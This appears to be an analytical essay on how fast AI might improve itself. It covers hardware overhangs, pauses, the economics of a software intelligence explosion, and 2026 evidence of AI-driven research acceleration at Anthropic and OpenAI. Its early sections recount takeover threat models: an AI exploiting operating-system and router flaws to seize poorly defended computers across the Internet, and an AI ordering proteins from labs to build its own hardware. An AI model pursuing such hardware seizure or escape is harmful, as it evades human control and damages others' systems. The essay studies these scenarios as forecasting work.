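Even an AI that kept improving its code would eventually get all it could from existing computers. In 1998 Yudkowsky distinguished the Transcend Point from a later "Singularity Point", where each gain in intelligence also brings more computing power. Before the Singularity Point, he wrote, the AI's computing power could grow only at the pace of Moore's law, up to a maximum of the whole Internet. Nanotechnology was supposed to remove that limit by letting the AI make new computers without waiting for chip factories.

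Yudkowsky's account of how an AI would get faster processors hardly changed between 2001 and 2013. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an AI that emails protein designs to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. The AI uses the proteins to build improved ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins in cells, and then uses the ribosomes to build faster processors.

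In both versions, an AI that can predict protein structures is also clever enough to escape the limits of existing hardware. AlphaFold showed that the two abilities can be separate, since it was a specialised program that could do nothing else. The scenario still depends on the assumption that an AI could design working molecular machines with very few experiments. With a 72-hour turnaround, three attempts in sequence take nine days, but a hundred take 300 days. The AI could run many attempts at once, but not those that depended on earlier results. If the nanotechnology step took years, an AI could still become much more intelligent on existing computers. After that, its growth would depend on how fast people built more.

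### Eating the Internet

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late 2008, when he and Robin Hanson debated whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. The debate took place in a long series of blog posts, later published as a book. One of these posts, *Hard takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), describes a hypothetical AI running on a cluster of a thousand processors. It is improving itself, but so slowly that the changes it already has in mind would take fifty years. It then studies the code of operating systems and routers, finds flaws, and takes over "all the poorly defended computers on the Internet".

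He called this a "resource bonanza", in which the AI has far more hardware to run on but its software is no better than before. He didn't think the extra hardware would do much for a stupid program, and he wouldn't have feared Cyc, a database of common-sense facts, even on a computer the size of the Moon. For a program somewhere between Deep Blue's brute-force search and human understanding, he guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make improvement ten times as fast.

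At that speed, the fifty years of changes would still take five years. To become a hard takeoff, the improvement would also have to compound. Yudkowsky expected it to, because every later improvement to the software would apply to 10,000 times as much hardware. In 2013 he gave the example of an innovation that costs $1 million and improves everything a company does by 1%, which is a terrible investment for a $10 million company but a great one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, extra hardware can make more software improvements worthwhile, and so raise k above 1.

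His other comparison was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. In the reactor, k was the average number of neutrons each neutron produced in the next round of fission. Each added layer of bricks raised k until the reaction could sustain itself, though the way it worked hadn't changed. When Fermi let it run, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

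The chain reaction grew so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Yudkowsky wrote that if all the neutrons had come out at once, the same k would have doubled their number every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. An AI's rounds of improvement could differ just as much in length. Rewriting a few lines of code may take seconds, but training and testing a new neural network may take months.

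Yudkowsky argued that a slow takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, because otherwise improvement would either fizzle out or race ahead. A commenter objected that the equation in Yudkowsky's own post does not support this. In compound growth, a quantity y grows at a rate of m × y, and m can have any value. If m is 0.7 per day, y doubles about every day, and if m is 0.7 per year, y doubles about every year. No special value separates fast growth from slow growth, so somebody has to estimate m. Another commenter, Phil, thought that if nobody could predict the course of a takeoff mathematically, nobody could rule out one that lasted six months. Yudkowsky replied that people would find only a narrow range of speeds gradual, and an AI was unlikely to fall within it by chance.

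Like Rogers, a third commenter expected an AI to have little code and a vast learned structure, which even the AI would struggle to understand. Today's systems are much like this, so rewriting source code is a less promising route to superintelligence than Yudkowsky thought.

Evidence from deep learning does support his view that extra hardware is valuable. By the scaling law given earlier, a tenfold increase in training compute removes about 30% of a model's avoidable loss, so a 10,000-fold increase would remove about three quarters of it. By comparison, Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much training compute as GPT-3. But to get this benefit, an AI would have to train a new model, which would require suitable chips with fast connections between them.

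A leading developer's AI would have much less to gain by taking over other people's computers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. If its AI seized all the others, it would have only nine times as much computing power. An AI that started on a thousand chips, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, would have over 10,000 times as much.

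He also mentioned a legal alternative. An AI might discover a service with almost unlimited demand, rent huge amounts of computing power, and use only half of it to pay the bills. AI companies now do something like this by selling access to their models, but OpenAI took two years, rather than five minutes, to increase its computing power 17-fold.

That gradual growth is closer to what Hanson expected, according to a 2013 description by Yudkowsky, who noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. The first AIs would be expensive and do only a small part of the world's work. Their share would grow as they became cheaper, until the world economy was doubling in somewhere between a month and a year. No single AI would matter much compared with an economy of seven billion people, which would produce most of the progress in AI. On this view, computers would switch to running AI a few at a time, as doing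 so became worth the cost, so there would be no large stock of unused computers available to the first AI.

### Late software and a sudden takeoff

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg generalised the overhang argument into a rule about timing. They were responding to writers such as Moravec who predicted human-level AI from hardware trends alone. Sandberg summarised their reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

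If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as somebody can afford to run it. It will use most of its owners' computing power, and after that it can grow only as fast as they get more. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving long after it is good enough to run such an AI. Suppose the software arrives twenty years after that point and computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months to two years. The budget that could once have run one AI will then run between 1,000 and 10,000. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early singularity would be gradual and a late one sharp, and that it was hard to argue for one that was both late and smooth.

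Other writers soon made similar arguments. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, quoted in *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), said the overhang was growing every year that AI remained unsolved. He said the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed, and would also have "an Internet worth of computers to take over". Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute wrote in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that AIs could copy themselves across the available hardware until they outnumbered people.

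Thousands of copies of an AI might not be enough to explain a sudden takeoff. Sandberg thought software would come late because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. He wrote that 10,000 people working for a year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten years, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The same limit would probably apply to 10,000 AIs. Spare hardware would help more if it made each AI think faster.

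In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky had suspected that a medium-sized cluster with the right software could think much faster than a person, even if it did fewer operations in total than a brain. He called this a "subtler sort of hardware overhang". Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so anything people do in a second can involve only about a hundred steps in a row, while a processor can do two billion. Faster thinking would solve the problem of thinking time, but Sandberg's researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

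Bostrom brought the idea to a wider audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance because the AI's owners can improve it just by giving it more computers. A content overhang also lowers recalcitrance. This is Bostrom's term for the store of human writing that an AI could read as soon as it could understand it.

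In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, part of an online reading group on the book, one participant replied that AI developers had probably used up both overhangs already, and that each could help only once. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* likewise argued that developers with a promising AI would already be running it on nearly as much hardware as they could get, since otherwise they would be giving up potential gains.

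Deep learning has largely borne this out. Developers train on trillions of tokens of human writing, so a future model won't have much new human writing left to learn from. Their largest runs also use enormous amounts of hardware, which weakens Shulman and Sandberg's either-or argument. They treated hardware as piling up unused during the search for software, but researchers found methods that work better with more computing power, and companies bought hardware to match. AI can arrive late this way and still have little spare hardware for training.

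### What "overhang" means now

The word has since spread to other kinds of stored-up potential. The author of *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short essay on the subject, asked friends what a hardware overhang was and got several different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considered this useless, because with arbitrarily good methods very little hardware would be enough. What matters is how much hardware an AI needs with the methods people actually have. The essay advises people to avoid the term or define it each time. Most uses have one of these meanings:

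- Spare hardware when the software arrives. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software for one.
- Room for more efficient software. A commenter on the essay proposed comparing the intelligence of the first human-level AI with what a better design could achieve using the same amount of training compute. Yudkowsky's AI with 99% of its hardware to spare has an overhang of this kind.
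- Progress stored up during a pause. If developers stop training larger models while chips and methods keep improving, they can make a bigger jump when they start again. The essay's own preferred definition covers this case: an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs.

"Overhang" also has a business meaning. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, September 2026) uses it for gaps that open up when models advance quickly, and suggests that a slowdown would help the leading AI companies by giving them time to close these gaps.

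### How many copies could a training cluster run?

Spare hardware in the first sense does exist for today's AI, for a reason that the early writers hardly considered. A developer needs a huge number of chips to train a model and can use the same chips to run it. Take the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, which 10,000 chips could train in three weeks:

1. Together the chips do 10,000 × (5 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second.
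2. Writing a token takes 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations, so the cluster can write 25 million tokens per second.
3. At 10 tokens per second each, faster than most people talk, that is enough for 2.5 million copies.

The model's size doesn't affect this result if the training time stays the same. Training on a token takes three times as many operations as writing one, so a cluster that trained the model on 15 trillion tokens in three weeks could write 45 trillion in the next three.

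Limited memory lowers the figure. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 200 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which leaves 440 for the text the copies are working on. In a network designed like Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, each token takes up about a third of a megabyte, so a copy working on 10,000 tokens needs 3.3 gigabytes. One server can hold about 133 such copies, and the whole cluster about 166,000.

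The chips also have to read nearly all of this memory for every token they generate. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so each pass takes about 24 milliseconds, and each copy can generate about 42 tokens per second. The cluster would therefore produce as much text as 700,000 copies running at 10 tokens per second, a little over a quarter of the original figure. Shorter texts or fewer bits per parameter would raise this number.

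*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* forecasts what would happen if AI took over AI research. It starts from a similar number, with a company that has 30,000 AIs as good as the top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. By the end, the company might have 30 million superintelligent AIs.

Shulman and Sandberg's early AI would have more computing power for running copies than they thought. Even if training it took every chip its developer owned, the developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies on those chips as soon as training finished. But developers also need the chips for experiments, customers and the next training run, so running more copies leaves fewer chips for those uses.

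Companies already run hundreds of thousands of copies of their models without a hard takeoff. The copies are of limited use for AI research while people still have to plan the work and check the results. Once the copies no longer need this help, a developer could have a research staff larger than any company's within days. That would be the closest thing to the sudden change the early writers expected, although the copies would still have to share chips for their experiments.

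### What a pause stores up

People who oppose a pause in AI development sometimes argue that it would only create an overhang. Chips and methods would improve during the pause, so the first models trained afterward would be much better than the last ones trained before it. People would get less practice with models of intermediate ability.

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter wondered whether it was a real pause, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the later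 stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reported that in the group's model the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which the group considered a slight underestimate. On that estimate, Anthropic would make up about 95% of the lost time because its research would continue during the delay.

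By the earlier figures, larger training runs and better methods together multiply the effective size of a leading run by roughly 30 each year, or about 1.5 over six weeks. A developer that paused large training runs for a year but kept buying chips and doing research could therefore make a 30-fold jump when it resumed. But it would end up no further ahead than if it had never paused, and probably not as far, since it would have had no new models to help with the research or bring in money for chips.

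The overhang would be smaller if the pause also restricted experiments and chip production, because there would be less to catch up on afterwards. Sandberg had already suggested in 2010 that if software was the limiting factor, governments might deliberately slow Moore's law so that a late breakthrough would not come when a huge stock of hardware was already available. He added that few people would want to do this.

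The measures companies discussed in late 2026 mostly did not restrict hardware. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up, but in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on pretraining loss. Companies would cross each limit only once they could better understand and monitor their models. As Kaplan pointed out, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so models could keep improving in other ways while the limit was in force.

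A wait before each model's use in research would slow progress more than a single delay in pretraining, because it would interrupt AI's work on building better AI. Lifland's group estimated that a 14-day wait, repeated throughout the takeoff, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

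*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. Lifland wanted a limit on the computing power that companies could use for AI research, and an immediate pause while governments tried to negotiate an international slowdown.

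## How fast could AI improve on a fixed stock of hardware?

Lifland's proposed limit on computing power for AI research would slow a company down only if its AIs could not make up for the missing chips with better software. Yudkowsky expected that they could, at least for a while, because his seed AI would rewrite itself into a far better program on the computers it already had. Researchers now call this a software intelligence explosion: AI takes over AI research, each generation finds better methods than the last, and progress accelerates without any added hardware. The main reason to doubt it is that AI research itself needs a lot of hardware.

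### What experiments cost

The early writers mostly overlooked this because they pictured a program editing its own code. A programmer who speeds up a sorting routine can check within seconds that it works and how much faster it is. But researchers can't tell from a new network design how good the trained model will be, so they have to train one and measure it. Bradbury came closest in 2001, when he wrote that an AI would need spare computing power to test altered copies of itself, but he was thinking of running the copies, which takes far less computation than training each one.

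*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI plans experiments, includes a small example. A researcher must pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, then train a network with 33.5 million parameters on them to predict text well in all nine. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, each attempt takes about 10<sup>17</sup> operations, or a little over three minutes on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier, so the researcher can try dozens of selections in a day.

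Results from such a small network may not hold for a large one. Testing a change on the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would take 10,000 chips about three weeks. A company with only those chips could run 17 such tests a year, however many researchers it had. Companies therefore run most experiments at a smaller scale and extrapolate, but together these experiments still use a lot of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

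This is why Kaplan could credit better methods with most of the recent progress and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some theoretical work still leaves experiments out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a fixed stock of chips but counts only the work of the AI researchers running on them. It acknowledges that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress, but leaves that for later research.

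### Does each improvement pay for the next?

Suppose for now that experiments don't limit progress. Progress could still slow down, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Davidson, of the research group Forethought, asks how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Call this number r. Software "doubles" when achieving a given ability takes half as many operations, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

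After each doubling, then, research goes twice as fast. But to double the software again, the total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup>/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next ones go like this:

| r | Time compared with the previous doubling | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 6, 12, 24, 48 |
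| 1 | The same | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |

Progress accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. This threshold corresponds to k = 1 in Yudkowsky's 1998 feedback loop. With r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 20 months, so at some point the AI would hit a limit that the formula omits.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. They also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1 if research effort still tripled.

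The table considers only the number of AI researchers, but better AIs should also do better research. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by measuring ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the scale that Ho and colleagues built from test scores. Each point corresponds to a gain of about 15% in the efficiency of AI methods. If r is 1, each added point has to make research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself.

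They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, and in a company survey its engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The engineers probably overestimated, which would make the true figure lower.

But the conclusion depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues found, and research effort still triples, the threshold drops from 15% to about 9%, which almost exactly matches the estimate. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold drops to 7%, and progress would already be self-sustaining. Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run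 coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

### When labour outruns the experiments

To bring experiments back in, economists use a formula that they normally apply to factories, with machines and workers as the inputs:

output = (a·K<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a)·L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

In AI research, K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour by people or AIs, and the output is the speed at which software improves. The weight a sets how much compute matters at the start, and ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, both inputs are essential, and a shortage of compute limits how fast software can improve, however much labour is added.

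Take a = 0.5 and K = L = 1, which gives an output of 1, or today's speed. Then let L grow without limit while K stays at 1:

1. If ρ is negative, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero, and the output approaches 0.5<sup>1/ρ</sup>.
2. For ρ = −1, that is 0.5<sup>−1</sup> = 2, so unlimited labour can only double the speed.
3. For ρ = −0.2, it is 0.5<sup>−5</sup> = 32.

When ρ is 0, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling. The table shows how many times as fast as today software would improve:

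| Research labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the values in the columns are still close. A company whose research had sped up two- or threefold would have trouble telling from the speedup alone whether it was about to hit a ceiling.

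The ceiling also depends on a, which should roughly equal compute's share of research spending at the start. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8.

### How well can labour replace compute?

Epoch AI used this formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion. Nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. It concluded that an explosion would stop before software became ten times as efficient.

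Davidson answered in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note. His objections to borrowing a figure from factories include these:

- Economists typically measured ρ where the ratio of labour to machines varied by a factor of about two. A software intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten.
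- Their figures describe more workers, while AI research would also get smarter and faster ones. Eight AI researchers guessed in a survey that progress would go six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.
- Better methods make experiments cheaper. If training takes half as many operations, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability, so K does not really stay fixed.
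- Companies can switch to kinds of research that need less computing, such as small experiments or software that helps a finished model use tools.

Even if better methods allow experiments that need less compute, a sceptic can object that small experiments may mislead and only large ones count. Better methods don't increase the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest training run. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet progress in methods did not slow down. This is good evidence against a hard limit on progress, but companies also hired many more researchers over those years, which may have hidden a weaker limit.

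Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds the alternatives hard to believe. A ρ of −0.4 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could make software improve only about six times as fast as it does now. His doubt rests on intuition rather than measurement, and he says that a sceptic could simply accept the low ceiling. He put the chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck at 10–40%. He defined an explosion as better software multiplying effective training compute by at least 100,000 in under a year, without more hardware. At a growth rate of sixfold a year, that gain would take almost six and a half years.

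Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to directly measure substitution between computing and researchers in AI companies. They looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the companies responded by using a lot more computing per employee, that would suggest that one can replace the other.

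By this measure they can. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.6% rise in computing per employee, equivalent to a ρ of about 0.6, so there would be no ceiling. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted experiments in proportion to the company's largest training runs, the 2.6% became −0.1%. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

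So the same data support either an explosion or no speed-up, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data set also has only 27 observations, and its weakest figures are for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's figure for the same company and year implies that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter much if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. If it changed, the finding of no speed-up could be badly wrong, because assuming a fixed ratio amounts to holding the number of large experiments steady.

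Even with plentiful experiments, progress might stall if AI improved only some parts of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them need almost no compute but cannot improve the other, the total only halves, as in Amdahl's law. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already gets 50% of a chip's peak speed can at best become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI research is likely to go through "growth spurts" that end when the easy part is done.

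Fixed hardware could also leave good methods unused. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements helped large training runs most. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme version of this pattern as an illustration, in which better methods stop improving a model once they are as good as the available training compute can exploit. An AI could then keep inventing methods but gain nothing from them until somebody bought more chips. But researchers may have found so many methods for large runs because they expected their budgets to grow. With a fixed budget, they would have more reason to look for methods that worked within it.

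### Faster progress at Anthropic

By late 2026, AI was doing enough research that METR sent a team to Anthropic to check whether AI progress had accelerated. From 12 August to 29 October, the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

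The main measurement is reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier rate was too low or its models were less tuned to the tests than other companies' were.

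METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast.

Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence was confidential and could help other developers speed up. METR reported that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

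*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is weaker evidence about fixed hardware than it may seem, because Anthropic was quadrupling its spending on computing every year, which gave its researchers, human and AI, more chips to experiment on each month. A bottleneck would be much easier to notice at a company that had stopped buying chips.

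Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. On 10 November the company stated in its amended share prospectus that it had met the policy's threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

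### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

The jump in OpenAI's data is much larger. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses this record for METR. The record covers 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

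AI's help with research is one possible cause. Another is that OpenAI had a lot of catching up to do. In gw's Shortform (2026), the LessWrong user gw pointed out that the break coincides with a model that Greg Brockman had described as the result of two years of research, and that OpenAI had by most accounts failed to scale up pretraining during those years. In this explanation, human researchers solved the problem, applied the improvements they had saved up, and trained larger models on chips the company already had. The break would then reflect progress stored up during a pause, which is one meaning of "overhang". gw did not claim that this was certain, but thought it should be the default explanation unless another proved better.

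The loss curve also differs from broader measures of capability. On 5 December, METR researchers tried to explain why two capability indices had stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss had not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Loss would not measure this, just as it does not measure gains from reinforcement learning. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls therefore doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

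### Getting more out of each experiment

Neither company's record shows how much progress AI could make with a fixed amount of computing. TasteVal comes closer because it gives every researcher, human or AI, the same 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They separated it from programming in this way:

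1. The researcher gets one of eight open-ended problems, such as how to pretrain a language model or choose its training data, and describes an experiment in words.
2. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result.
3. The researcher uses the report to plan the next experiment, until the 40 hours of computing or 120 hours of real time run out.

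Twenty-four experts, many with experience at companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Nvidia, tried the problems, with at least two experts on each. Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 AI models with the best human attempt on each problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An efficiency of 2 means a model needs half as much computing time as the expert to reach the same score. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

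In the formula for research output, better use of experiments has the same effect as a larger K. If the result carried over to a whole company, a 2.3-fold gain would raise the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 from 32 to about 74. Better taste could therefore raise the ceiling without new chips, and would keep raising it for as long as taste kept improving.

But the quality of the models' final results rose much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months over the whole period with no recent acceleration. The problems were also easier to check than most real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of two Claude models fell by half or more, although with so few problems this could be chance. The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck, and one of them rarely repeated an experiment to check.

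A researcher who can predict a result does not need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the results of earlier ones. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap by late 2030. Experiments would then be most useful where the models were still unsure.

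None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Most tuned a known method or combined several. But the human experts invented nothing either, so the problems may not have required anything new.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked through about 1,600 experiments from the models' most efficient runs, including failed and rejected ones, and found no new components. They think the models have improved on TasteVal mainly by getting better at tuning and adapting known methods, so progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas.

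Taste also includes choosing which problems to work on, which TasteVal doesn't measure. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models judged 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among people. On this evidence, AI in late 2026 was better at getting results on a given problem than at choosing which problem to work on.

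### Days, months or years?

Around 2001, Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff to last hours, days or weeks. At the speed METR found at Anthropic, a week brings about two weeks' worth of earlier progress. Three years of progress in one week would take research 156 times as fast as today's. Using the ceilings from the formula with a = 0.5, one can work out how long those three years would take with unlimited research labour and fixed compute:

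| ρ | Highest speed | Time for three years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 18 months |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 6 months |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 5 weeks |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 1 day |

These times do not account for diminishing returns, which would lengthen them, or for experiments that need less compute or are better chosen, which would shorten them. A takeoff in days is possible in this model only if labour can replace compute almost completely. Even in the optimistic case, research would take time to reach top speed, because unlimited labour would not be available on the first day.

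Training takes time too. Shortening the three-week run in the earlier example to an hour would require methods about 500 times as efficient, which would take roughly three and a half years if efficiency grew sixfold a year. An AI could improve in the meantime through reinforcement learning or better use of tools, but a takeoff that needed several new pretrained models in a row could not finish in days unless most of these efficiency gains came first.

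People who take a software intelligence explosion seriously therefore make forecasts in months and years. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that results from single chips apply to the largest companies' research.

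Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's findings at Anthropic to reach a shorter timescale, writing that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also thought that AI might be less than a year from fully improving itself, but wrote that bottlenecks or mistaken estimates, among other things, could prevent this. Both extrapolated from a company that was adding chips as fast as it could, so their estimates are little help in judging how far AI would get if the supply stopped growing.
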